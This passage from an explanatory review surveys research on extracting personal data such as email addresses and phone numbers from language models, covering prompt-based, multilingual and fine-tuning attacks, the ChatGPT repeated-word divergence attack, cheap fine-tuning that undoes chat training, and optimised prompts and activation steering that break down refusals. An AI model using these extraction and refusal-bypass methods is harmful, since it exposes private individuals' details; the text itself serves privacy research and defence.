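The study's headline figure, a rise of up to fivefold, comes from the first row, the weakest attack. Part of that rise occurs because the software picked tokens at random in the first and last rows, which makes any single try less likely to succeed. With greedy decoding, one try with GPT-J recovered 3.9% from the name alone and 21.5% from the original text. The many tries recovered 3.6 times as much as that from the name alone and 1.8 times as much from the original text.

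The prompt mattered at least as much as the number of tries. A bare request for someone's details resembles little in the Enron archive, where addresses and numbers tend to follow headers and signatures. Adding text from a real email makes the prompt more like the training text that contained the data, even if that email concerns somebody else. An attacker who wants Ines's number might similarly add text from a page on which another choir lists its own contact.

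The effect is clearest with phone numbers, which are harder to extract than email addresses. *PII-Compass* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-J on 1,952 people from the Enron emails. Six hand-written requests containing the person's name each recovered at most about 0.15% of the numbers. Together, 128 differently worded requests written by GPT-4 recovered only 0.92%. Repeating one request 128 times, with the model's output sampled at random, recovered at most 1.3%. But putting 128 different pieces of real email text ahead of one request recovered 3.9%. Further combinations of text, length and wording, 2,308 in all, raised this to 6.86%, or about one person in fifteen.

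They also compared numerical representations of the prompts for 100 people. Adding another person's email text moved a prompt closer to the text that actually preceded the numbers, but adding programming code moved it further away.

This attack requires real text from the same source as the target's data. When Nakka and colleagues replaced it with imitation office emails written by GPT-3.5, the yield dropped substantially. The original text is also hard to improve on. Liu and colleagues searched for the best possible prompt, using hundreds of times more queries, and the result barely outperformed the 50 tokens that had preceded the passage in training.

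Worked examples seem to help for a similar reason. The attacker lists several people with their email addresses, then gives the target's name and lets the model continue the list. In *PII-Scope*, invented people with real domains worked almost as well as real people, while invented people with invented domains did notably worse. Much of the benefit apparently came from the real domains, which GPT-J had seen in training, rather than from showing the model what to do. Which people the attacker listed mattered more than how many, and two well-chosen examples could match 32. Worked examples recovered at most 0.36% of phone numbers.

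In all of these tests, a hit means the right value appears somewhere among the outputs. With 768 tries per person, the attacker may have hundreds of candidates and no list of real values to check them against. The percentages don't account for the work of sorting through them.

### Several versions of one model

An attacker can also give the same prompt to more than one model. Two models trained on the same text don't memorise exactly the same parts of it, so each may produce items that the other misses. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) measured this with Pythia and OLMo, another model family with public training data, and counted a passage as extracted if any combination of prompt and model produced it.

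Longer prompts and larger models extracted more on average, but some passages could be extracted only with a shorter prompt or a smaller model. The most effective single change was to combine several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. This extracted more than 1.5 times as much as the best checkpoint alone. Varying prompts and models together increased extraction up to twofold. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered extraction rates, but an attacker who combined all these variations still extracted as much from the deduplicated models as the best single set-up did from models trained with the duplicates.

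The researchers used software to find 2,000 items of personal data in the Pile and gave the models the text before each one. The best single set-up produced 22.16% of the items within the next 100 tokens. Combining model sizes raised this to 30.97%, and combining checkpoints to 33.07%. Some of these may be guesses from clues in the prompt, which is Luo and colleagues' objection to such tests. The gain from combining models is smaller than the gains from better prompts in *PII-Scope*.

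Companies sell models in several sizes and update them regularly, though they don't usually release half-trained checkpoints. If these different sizes and versions share training data, which outsiders can rarely confirm, an attacker can query all of them. According to More and colleagues, each further source adds less than the one before, while the attacker still has to generate and check every extra output.

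### Finds that lead to further finds

Each successful extraction may give the attacker another example to use in later attempts. Nakka and colleagues' *PII-Scope* tested this with the learned prefix from the table, a string of numbers that takes the place of words at the start of the prompt. The attacker tunes the prefix on people whose addresses are already known, which requires access to the model's weights. After each round, the researchers added the addresses they had found and tuned the prefix again. Over ten rounds, average extraction rates for the four request wordings rose from 4.0–7.3% to 8.3–10.5%, with little gain after the fifth round. The method works only if the attacker can tell which extracted addresses are correct.

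In *Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning* (2025), Cheng, Meng and colleagues applied the same idea to commercial models without access to their weights. Their main attack is untargeted, which gives an attacker a large advantage. By the reasoning of Liu and colleagues, if each of a million protected strings takes at least a billion tries to extract on average, the guarantee against an attacker who will accept any of them is only about a thousand tries.

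The attack starts with the details of 50 real people in one profession, which the researchers collected from the web. Where possible, they chose details that appeared online after the model's training ended. Each prompt shows the model some of these records and asks for a record of another person in the same profession. If a web search confirms the answer, the new record joins the pool of examples, and eventually the confirmed records replace the original ones. The software also learns to favour examples that have led to correct answers.

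Cheng and colleagues ran 500 queries for each of four professions (lawyers, accountants, doctors and journalists) on each of four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four were assistants with safety training, and newer models have since replaced them. The 8,000 queries produced 3,912 confirmed records:

3,912 / 8,000 = 48.9%.

The figure is a share of queries, so it doesn't mean that the models revealed the details of half the people they had information about. The rate ranged from 35.5% for GPT-3.5 to 65.6% for GPT-4o. Each confirmed record cost about 1.2 US cents.

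To confirm a record, the researchers searched Google for an exact match, used a language model to pick out matching details from the pages, and checked a random sample by hand. Only 1,187 records, from 14.8% of queries, matched on name, email address and phone number together. The others matched on name and either email address or phone number. The researchers acknowledge that a model might work out an email address from a person's name and job. When their software selects examples, it therefore treats a match on name and email address alone as a failure, but the 48.9% figure includes such matches.

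Feeding extracted records back into the pool of examples raised the extraction rate greatly. For accountants, GPT-4o's rate was 65.0% with the full method and 24.2% when the pool never changed. Simple repetition helped much less. Five runs of the whole experiment yielded 7,919 distinct records, about twice as many as one run, for five times the queries.

Nearly all of these records counted only if a search engine could find them, so the attack is mostly a cheap way to collect public contact details in bulk. It sometimes also recovered details from pages that were no longer accessible. In archived copies of such pages, the researchers later found 37 email addresses and 90 phone numbers that the first search had failed to confirm. Ines's number would belong to this group because its web page is gone.

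Cheng and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on commercial and open models. These attacks first have a model write a short description of the person and guess their email domain or area code, then add both to the prompt. With GPT-J, the extraction rate for one set of email addresses rose from 0.95% with the name alone to 62.85%. Most of this rise is weak evidence of memorisation, because the examples in the prompt had the same domain as the target, so the model had to supply only the part before the @. *PII-Scope* kept one person per domain to prevent this. With Enron phone numbers, the same method never got above 1.93% on GPT-J.

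GPT-4 did much better on a broader sample from the Pile, giving the correct phone number for 26.9% of people when the prompt contained only their name and some unrelated examples. Guessing from the name does not easily explain this result.

### The same passage in another language

All the attacks so far used text in the language of the training data. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on someone's details in English would also output them when prompted in French, German, Italian or Spanish. They used a language model to translate the 200 tokens before each of 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers in English web pages from the Pile. They searched the web for 200 of the translations for each type of item and found no exact copies,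 so the translations were probably not in the models' training data.

The researchers tested three older models trained mainly on English (GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-Neo) and four multilingual ones (two each from Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5). They also had models paraphrase the passages, changing the wording and sentence order while keeping names, dates and web addresses. The table gives the number of correct items for three of the seven models. Ranges cover the four languages.

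| Item and model | English original | Faithful translation | English paraphrase | Paraphrase in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, GPT-J 6B | 726 | 108–121 | 226 | 7–71 |
| Email, Llama 3.2 3B | 329 | 183–195 | 78 | 15–47 |
| Email, Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 193–227 | 123 | 13–51 |
| Phone, GPT-J 6B | 495 | 5–21 | 50 | 3–22 |
| Phone, Llama 3.2 3B | 388 | 55–111 | 34 | 13–35 |
| Phone, Qwen2.5 7B | 285 | 10–61 | 31 | 4–23 |

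Translated prompts worked on every model, but far better on the four multilingual ones. On those, they extracted 43% to 69% as many correct email addresses as English prompts did, compared with 12% to 17% on the English-centred models. For Twitter handles, the figures were 61% to 91% on the multilingual models and 23% to 45% on the English-centred ones, and for phone numbers, 4% to 29% and 0.4% to 4%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-J and the larger Qwen model are similar in size. Nazare and colleagues describe these percentages as the share of English leaks that recur, but they are ratios of two totals, and translated prompts may have extracted some items that English prompts did not.

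Changing the original wording reduced extraction more than changing the language did, at least in the multilingual models. Qwen2.5 7B produced about 200 correct email addresses from a faithful translation but only 123 from an English paraphrase. For GPT-J, which has little ability in Italian or German, changing the language reduced extraction more. Changing both cut the number of handles and email addresses to about a tenth of the English total. Poor paraphrases may explain part of that drop, since the researchers checked them and found that many of the Italian and Spanish ones had not kept the original meaning.

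The models' internal activity fits this pattern. In the middle layers of the multilingual models, a faithful translation of the passage preceding a handle or email address usually changed this activity less than an English paraphrase did. The researchers infer that these layers represent content largely independently of language. They did not alter the layers to see whether the leaks stopped, so the evidence is correlational.

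The study does not control for guessing. A faithful translation keeps names and web addresses, so a model could work out an email address from the Italian version as easily as from the English one. Phone numbers offer fewer such clues, and leaks of phone numbers also carried over least. Clues can't be the whole explanation, though, because the paraphrases were meant to keep the same names and web addresses, and they still eliminated most of the leaks.

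The results mean that a developer who tests a multilingual model only in English may miss leaks in other languages. But they don't show that a stranger gains anything by switching language, because every prompt came from the page that held the data, and an attacker who knew only Ines's name would not have that page to translate.

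## Is data used for fine-tuning easier to extract?

Fine-tuning data is often easier to extract, mainly because each record makes up a much larger share of the training data. A 200-token web page is about one part in 50 billion of a pre-training collection of 10 trillion tokens. If the furniture shop fine-tunes its chatbot on 5,000 customer records of similar length, Ines Kovar's record is one part in 5,000. Fine-tuning also tends to go through the data several times, and little or no later text overwrites what the model learned from it. Dataset size and timing also affected how much the *Hubble* models memorized in pre-training.

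Fine-tuning data are often more sensitive, too. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAP* that what makes a fine-tuned model valuable is often data an organisation cannot share, such as patient records and hiring files. Someone who extracts a lawyer's office number from a model trained on web text could probably have found it with a search engine, but a hospital's records aren't online, and a name from them can reveal that the person was a patient.

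### Early stopping protects personal details least

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied when this memorisation occurs. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each sensitive token:

advantage = log *p*(token, model trained on the record) − log *p*(token, model trained on the other half).

Both models learn the patterns the halves share, so these patterns cancel out. A large advantage means one model learned something from that particular record. The researchers used this score and three others on student essays containing real personal details, invented job applications, and medical cases with invented patient identifiers. Most of the models had between 70 million and 1 billion parameters.

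Models memorised more when the dataset was smaller and when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was higher. Developers often use early stopping, which ends training when the model's error on held-out text stops falling. When training continued past that point, memorisation kept rising until the model had made roughly ten times as many passes over the data, then levelled off.

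Early stopping therefore removes much of the memorisation, but it works worst for rare details that the model can't predict. In one experiment, the answers to 20 of the 2,000 training examples were random four-digit numbers that appeared nowhere in the prompts, so the model could only memorise them. When the researchers trained a model on those 20 examples alone, the held-out error stopped improving after one pass. When they used the full set, training continued for several more passes because the model was still improving on the ordinary examples, and it memorised the numbers far more strongly. Similarly, each pass that improves the shop chatbot's answers about deliveries also trains it again on Ines's number.

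### Thousands of addresses from an empty prompt

*Private Investigator* (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much personal data an attacker can collect from a fine-tuned model without knowing its training data. The attack is untargeted, and the attacker can see token probabilities but not the weights. The attacker first tries very short prompts on a substitute model whose training data they know, counts the real personal data each prompt produces, and keeps a small set that works well and leads to varied text. They then use these prompts on the target model, favouring those whose outputs have high probability under the target model and those they have tried less often.

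The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 117 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on the Enron emails and on messages from a web standards body's mailing lists. Each attack generated 200,000 texts. The table shows the results for the largest model, Microsoft's Phi-2, after one pass through the Enron data. The new attack had two versions, and the table gives the better result for each type of data.

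| | In the training data | Empty prompt | Best earlier attack | Private Investigator | Share extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 75,307 | 5,119 | 5,732 | 6,079 | 8.1% |
| Phone numbers | 19,228 | 2,323 | 2,505 | 2,954 | 15.4% |
| Names | 163,420 | 33,066 | 34,780 | 36,385 | 22.3% |

The paper's headline gains of 1,254 email addresses, 634 phone numbers and 5,087 names compare the new attack with the weakest earlier attack in each case. Compared with the strongest, the gains are 347, 449 and 1,605. The new attack performed best in 17 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and data type. The empty prompt is more worrying for a company that has fine-tuned a model on its own mail, because it requires no skill and extracted most of what the best attack did.

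These figures don't all measure leakage from fine-tuning. Many names are common enough to guess. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) also object, in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, that a model may already have seen public collections such as the Enron emails in pre-training. One of the four models, the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, had certainly seen those emails, because they are in the Pile, its pre-training data.

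Makhlouf and colleagues tested the same model without fine-tuning and extracted an average of at most 15 real Enron addresses per 5,000 outputs. At that rate, the 200,000 outputs Keum and colleagues used would yield at most about 600 addresses, even if no batch of 5,000 repeated an address from another. After fine-tuning, Keum and colleagues extracted 1,393 with an empty prompt and 2,513 with their own attack. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and lists of real addresses, but fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the difference.

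Much of the leakage depended on repetition. When Keum and colleagues removed repeated passages from the Enron data before fine-tuning, their attack on GPT-Neo found 50 addresses instead of 2,513. This drop overstates the effect of repetition alone, because removing so much text also made the model much worse at predicting emails. Generating more text from the model fine-tuned on the original data had diminishing returns. A million outputs produced about 4,000 addresses, 1.6 times as many from five times as many outputs.

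### Reconstructing one patient's details

Furukawa and Oprea studied targeted extraction, using personal data that no model could have been trained on before. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented people, and had a language model extend each into a longer conversation. In one, a patient asks the assistant to draft an email to her doctor that includes her date of birth and contact details. The personal data appear in the assistant's replies, which this kind of fine-tuning trains a model to produce.

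The attacker always knows the target's name and can see token probabilities. Their software builds a list of possible answers and, for cities and dates of birth, ranks the leading ones by

score = log *p*(answer, given a prompt about the target) − log *p*(answer, given a general prompt).

The subtraction lowers the rank of cities and dates that the model gives a high probability for any person. The researchers also left out New York and Los Angeles, which the base model predicted for nearly everyone.

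The table shows how often the correct answer was among the attacker's top 50 for Qwen2.5 7B after five passes through the medical conversations.

| What the attacker knows besides the name | City | Email address | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.7% | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| Background such as age and gender | 20.9% | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 19.8% | 21.0% | 0.4% |
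| A short summary of the symptoms | 20.0% | 20.7% | 0.4% |
| What the records generally look like | 22.3% | 21.1% | 0.2% |
| The target's own record, with personal data removed | 22.6% | 20.8% | 2.6% |

For cities and email addresses, knowing the general form of the records helped an attacker about as much as having the target's own record. This matters for the shop because any customer can see what its messages look like.

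With only the name and five guesses, rather than a generous fifty, the attacker got 4.6% of the email addresses from the fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, the attacker got 2.5% with five guesses and 7.9% with fifty. Furukawa and Oprea treat the increase as evidence of memorisation, but part of it may come from the model learning how the dataset's addresses are formed. The software that generated the addresses usually added letters or digits to a person's name, so training on many of them could make the model better at guessing others. Testing the model on invented people whose conversations were left out of training would separate the two explanations.

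The dates of birth show little useful leakage. If a patient's age leaves two possible years of birth, someone who lists 50 dates from those years has a 50 in 730, or 6.8%, chance of including the right one. The model's success rate was 1.5% when the prompt gave the patient's background, including age.

Attacks that work on web data may not work on fine-tuning data. Cheng and colleagues improved extraction by putting real people's details in the prompt as examples. But when Furukawa and Oprea added eight public examples to the name-only prompt, the share of email addresses found fell from 15.9% to 8.0%. The examples presumably made the model more likely to produce public data than data from the private conversations.

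Fine-tuning also increased extraction from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, since superseded, that was available only through Google's interface. The share of email addresses an attacker could find with just a name and 50 guesses rose from 5.5% to 13.2%.

A medical chatbot can also link a name to an illness. In *GEP*, Zhu and Tran (2025) built a small medical chatbot and inserted 1,000 pairs of invented names and real symptoms into its training conversations. Asking about each person in the wording of the inserted sentences recovered almost nothing, while prompts optimised using the model's weights recovered up to 60 times as much. When the inserted text used varied wording, the optimised prompts still recovered up to 4.53% of the symptoms tested. The attacker had an unrealistic advantage in that test, because the software tuned its prompts on half of the inserted pairs before testing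 them on the other half.

A dishonest contributor can make leakage worse when a company fine-tunes a model on conversations from the public. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) showed this with maths and coding questions rather than personal data.

### Names that the model never has to write

In many business uses, personal data appear only in the input. A hospital might train a model to write follow-up plans from discharge summaries, where only the summaries name the patient. Training doesn't optimize the model to produce the name, but it adjusts how the model processes the text containing it, so some trace of the name could remain in the weights.

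Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues tested this in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), using synthetic financial documents and two private collections from a Munich hospital, one of 2,553 pathology reports and the other of 26,306 discharge summaries. They mainly used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and prompted it with the 50 tokens before each name. On the financial documents, fine-tuning raised the share of names the model completed correctly from 10.0% to 11.3%. The high starting rate isn't surprising, since the synthetic data contain stock names such as "John Doe".

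The hospital data gave much weaker results. With greedy decoding, the model completed no names from the pathology reports, either before or after fine-tuning. From the discharge summaries, it completed one name before fine-tuning and an average of 0.8 afterwards, across five training runs. When given the first letter of each name, the model made 25 correct completions before fine-tuning and an average of 46 afterwards. But the number of different names barely changed (15 before, 14 after), so the fine-tuned model was producing a few names more often rather than exposing more patients.

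Another measure counted any output that matched a name in the hospital's data. With one prompt, the fine-tuned model produced 17,725 distinct matches, and the base model, which had never seen these private records, produced 17,282. Nearly all of these matches must therefore be ordinary names that happen to belong to patients.

Szep and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model gave the names in the discharge summaries higher probabilities than the base model did. This is consistent with memorisation, but a model that had only learned where names occur in hospital letters would also give them higher probabilities. Input-only memorisation is therefore a real possibility, but the increase in extraction is small on the synthetic data and hard to detect in the real records.

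### Does a larger model leak more?

The studies disagree about whether fine-tuning makes data easier to extract from larger models than from smaller ones. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 and gave the attacker a summary of each patient's symptoms and five guesses. Relative to the base model, fine-tuning changed the share of email addresses found by −0.6 percentage points with 3 billion parameters, +4.8 with 7 billion and +13.8 with 14 billion. Szep and colleagues found something closer to the reverse. Fine-tuning on discharge summaries generally increased the number of names they could extract from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, but not consistently from those with 8 to 12 billion, where the number was already higher before fine-tuning.

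The training methods may explain part of this. Furukawa and Oprea adjusted all the weights, while Szep and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, which may limit what the model can store. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect when they used early stopping, but larger models memorised more when training continued past that point. On the essays, the largest model memorised the most when all sizes shared a learning rate, and the least when its learning rate was lower. A company therefore can't tell from size alone how safe its model is.

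The evidence on dataset size is more consistent. The pathology reports seem to contradict it, because they were the smallest collection in their study and leaked the least. Szep and colleagues attribute this partly to how little personal data the reports contain. Their collections also differed in content and task, whereas Ustaomeroglu and colleagues changed the number of examples and kept the task the same, which is a better test of size.

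### Other people's records

Data about one person can also change another person's risk. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned several models on the result. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of training and tested each copy with the same kind of attack, using 25,000 short prompts taken from unrelated web pages.

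Many addresses that a model had memorised became impossible to extract later in training, and some of those later became extractable again. Others could not be extracted just after the model trained on them but became extractable later, as it trained on different text. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses. An audit soon after a model trains on a set of records can therefore miss addresses that further training will expose.

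Similar names seem to cause much of this effect. The researchers identified 177 such addresses, removed the later training text that contained the same names, and repeated that stage of training. Only 10 of the addresses (6%) could still be extracted. Some of the others might have disappeared anyway, because small changes in training affect which items a model memorises. In a separate test on four addresses, replacing the later text with a fresh random selection still made them extractable in about 36% of trials. That is well above 6%, though four addresses are too few for a precise comparison. If similar names are the cause, a later update containing another Kovar's details could expose Ines's.

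Adding records can have the same effect when a company retrains a model from scratch. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%, making three passes over the data for each. When the software picked tokens at random from the most probable ones, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of the set and 283 from the model trained on all of it. In 41 of 45 comparisons, adding new addresses made the attack recover more of the addresses already in the smaller set, and in the most extreme case it recovered about 7.5 times as many.

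Removing records can expose other people too. The researchers extracted all the addresses they could from a model, deleted them from the training data, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, which is the strictest form of unlearning. The deleted addresses no longer came out, but the same prompts now produced others that had not come out before. The prompts stopped producing more addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

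Retraining always changes a model slightly, so Borkar and colleagues also retrained five models on the full data. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. The newly exposed addresses had also been among the more predictable ones for the original model, which suggests they were already close to being extractable. The experiments cover only email addresses, so it is unclear whether phone numbers, which share fewer fragments with one another, would behave the same way. But if the shop retrains its chatbot after Ines asks it to delete her record, it needs to test the new model for everyone else's data as well as hers.

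## What does safety training do to personal data already in the weights?

Safety training teaches a model to give replies people prefer, including refusals. It can make a model much less likely to output someone's phone number, but its objective doesn't require removing the number from the weights.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes a reply *y* to a prompt *x*, and a second model gives the reply a score *r*(*x*, *y*). In a common version of the method, the training software adjusts the weights to increase the average of

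*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)].

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives to the reply, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a number the developer chooses. The score is higher for replies people like, and the subtracted term penalises the model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. A polite refusal scores well when a prompt asks for a private person's phone number, so training makes refusals more likely after such questions.

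The software calculates all this only for the prompts in the training set. Suppose a base model, given the opening of the choir's page, continues with Ines Kovar's number 35% of the time. Safety training may reduce to almost nothing the chance that the model gives the number when asked directly. But if no training prompt looks like the choir's page, the software never measures the 35% and doesn't adjust the weights specifically to lower it. The figure may fall anyway, because each adjustment changes weights that the model also uses for other text.

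Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes memorisation as a property of the model and extraction as a property of its outputs. Safety training targets the outputs, and experiments are needed to determine how much it also changes the information stored in the weights.

A chatbot also leaks less because its software wraps the user's message in a dialogue format, so the model starts a reply instead of continuing the user's text as a base model would. When Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue a passage that broke off just before the number of people the BBC employs, it apologised that the user had not provided the full information. They later showed that the model had memorised the passage.

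Safety training can also add data to the weights. *Hubble* and the fine-tuning studies showed that models memorise text from late in training, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows that open models readily reproduce examples from this stage, including those used in reinforcement learning. If the examples include real conversations, any personal data left in them could also be memorised and reproduced.

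### Ordinary prompts obtain much less

Meta released Llama 2 both as base models and as chat models with safety training, so the two can be compared directly. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, prompted both kinds with 1,000 short snippets of Wikipedia and searched the outputs for runs of at least 50 tokens that also appear in a large collection of web text. They found such a run in 9.64% of the outputs from the largest base model and in none from its chat version. With only 1,000 outputs, the chat model's true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would still be a thirtyfold drop.

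Chat models also refuse many direct questions about people. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PIG*, asked four open chat models for the email addresses of people in the Enron emails. Llama 2 7B refused 90.9% of the requests, two other models about 61%, and Llama 3 8B 34.5%. None of the four gave a correct address.

How often a model refuses depends heavily on its developer and version. In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (2025), Nakka, Jiang and colleagues asked seven open models about the sexual orientation of 863 public figures. Depending on the model, 1.5% to 84% of replies gave an answer, whether true or false.

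### How ChatGPT dropped its assistant behaviour

In July 2023, Nasr and colleagues found a way to test whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, had memorised more text than it leaked in response to ordinary prompts. They used such prompts to generate 50 million tokens, and only 0.02% of these belonged to a copied run of 50 or more tokens. The rate was higher, at 0.031%, for OPT, a weak open model with 1.3 billion parameters. It was at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. Either ChatGPT had memorised very little, or its training was keeping memorised text out of its replies.

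Researchers gave ChatGPT a long repetitive task. It performed the task correctly for a while, then switched to unrelated text in the style of web pages, as a base model would. The researchers call this switch divergence. Much of the text was nonsense, but some was copied exactly from existing pages, including one person's email signature with contact details.

Nobody knows for certain why this happened. In pre-training, developers join many documents into one long text, separated by a special marker, so a model learns to ignore what came before the marker. Nasr and colleagues suspect that long repetition has a similar effect. They found that repetition in LLaMA 7B, an open model, brought part of the model's internal activity close to the pattern at the start of a document. But the model did not then emit training text, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

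Divergence raised the share of copied tokens about 150-fold, from 0.02% to roughly 3%. The increase is so large partly because ordinary prompts had produced so few copied tokens. The rate under divergence was about three times that of the related model without chat training.

The researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries. The 2025 version of the paper puts the number at 27,171, which works out to less than a cent per passage. ChatGPT had produced over 93% of them only once, so a longer attack would almost certainly have found many more. But somebody who wanted Ines's number would have had to wait for it to turn up by chance.

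OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers checked its outputs against nine terabytes of text from four public collections, including the Pile. They looked for their usual 50-token matches. This method misses any training data that is not in those collections. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them on the web, while the collections contained only 70.

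They searched 15,000 outputs for personal data using pattern-matching software and a language model, which flagged phone and fax numbers, email and street addresses, social media handles, web addresses, names and birthdays. They then looked up the flagged strings in the nine terabytes. They found that 16.9% of all outputs contained personal data that also appeared there, and that 85.8% of the outputs with something flagged held real data. Makhlouf and colleagues had found that only 1.7% of GPT-Neo's email-like strings were real, but they checked only against the Enron emails, and far more strings will have a match in a far larger collection.

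The 16.9% is a share of outputs that the researchers obtained by attacking the model, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see personal data. It also includes fax numbers and web addresses, many of which belong to organisations. The researchers say they recovered the details of "dozens of individuals". The 2025 version gives a lower figure of 9.5% (1,455 of 15,309 outputs). This figure covers only phone numbers and email addresses, which the researchers identified by their form without looking them up, so it is not a rate of verified leaks.

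### A refusal may hide something or nothing

Nasr and colleagues then tested whether ordinary prompting would reveal what ChatGPT had memorised. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had produced all of them under attack. The related model without chat training completed 75%. A tester using only the usual completion test would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorised hardly any of the passages. Since two models with different later training had memorised the same passages, they probably did so during pre-training.

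These were passages that ChatGPT was known to hold. For most people's details, a tester has no such knowledge, and a refusal looks the same whether or not there is anything behind it. The share of requests that obtain correct data is

share answered × share of answers that are correct.

Breaking down refusals raises the share answered, but the answers may all be wrong.

Wang and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that made the four models stop refusing. When the prompt named only the target, refusals fell to 0% and every reply contained something that looked like an email address, but none of the addresses was correct. When five worked examples were added to the direct requests, Llama 2 7B refused 77.0% and answered 12.5% correctly. With optimised prompts that also included the examples, it refused none and answered 62.5% correctly. Its refusals had therefore been suppressing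 correct answers, though the examples may have helped it work out some addresses it had not memorised.

Nakka and colleagues weakened refusals in three open models by adjusting the models' internal activity while they processed a question. Each model then stated a sexual orientation for 80% to 96% of the people whose orientation it had not disclosed at first. The study counted a person if the model gave any answer, true or false, in at least one of 66 settings, so this is not a rate of verified leaks. A second language model judged that most of these people had received at least one factually correct reply, but the researchers confirmed this by hand for only about ten people per model. Sexual orientation also has so few possible values that a model could easily guess it correctly at least once in 66 tries. Some replies named the person's partner, which is better evidence of memory, but these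 were public figures whose relationships the press had covered. The result is weak evidence of what the models hold on someone like Ines.

### Reversing the training for three dollars

The 2025 version of Nasr and colleagues' paper adds a second attack, which uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The researchers trained private copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue a text instead of answering it, which largely undid the chat training. This cost about $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. The training examples were either public documents from the Pile or passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT. They applied the same method to Llama 2's chat model. The table shows the share of 1,000 outputs that contained a copied run of at least 50 tokens.

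| Model | Before the attack | Fine-tuned on public documents | Fine-tuned on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

After training on the extracted passages, GPT-3.5 reproduced none of them, and fewer than one in a thousand of GPT-4's 50-token runs came from those passages, so the models were not simply repeating their new examples.

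The fine-tuning attack extracted more training text than the divergence attack but far less personal data. Pattern-matching software found phone numbers or email addresses in only three outputs from the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4. The rate at which a model copies training text is therefore a poor guide to how many people's details it will reveal, because that depends on which parts of the training data the attack extracts.

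Fine-tuning also gave the attacker more control. Given the opening of a passage that GPT-3.5 was known to have memorised, the fine-tuned model reproduced the next 50 tokens in over 75% of cases. It did so in about 4% of cases for excerpts from published books, which may or may not have been in the training data. The researchers also tried toxic web pages and news articles, but did not try to extract named people's details.

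### Other companies' models and the fixes

Divergence exposed training data mainly in GPT-3.5. The attack did not work on GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 outputs, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs were copied from training data, and they came from 23 documents. All twelve open models in the test also diverged, but those with published figures almost never produced training text afterwards. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on the same data many times to get more out of a small, cheap model, which would have increased memorisation.

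Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the repeated-word attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then, according to Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*, OpenAI had begun to filter out prompts with that kind of repetition. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT also began to flag such requests as violations of its rules. Both measures act on the user's request and don't change the weights. Nasr and colleagues expect the fine-tuning attack to be harder to stop without significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

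Some blocks operate outside the model. In December 2024, the ChatGPT apps stopped with an error message instead of writing the names of certain people, several of whom had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI's interface for programmers was unaffected. Someone who tested only the app might have concluded that the model contained no information about these people.

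### A later test on open chat models

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, tried to turn divergence into a more dependable method. They had noticed that when Llama 2's base model diverged, it produced memorised text only after a stretch in which it was very unsure what came next. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

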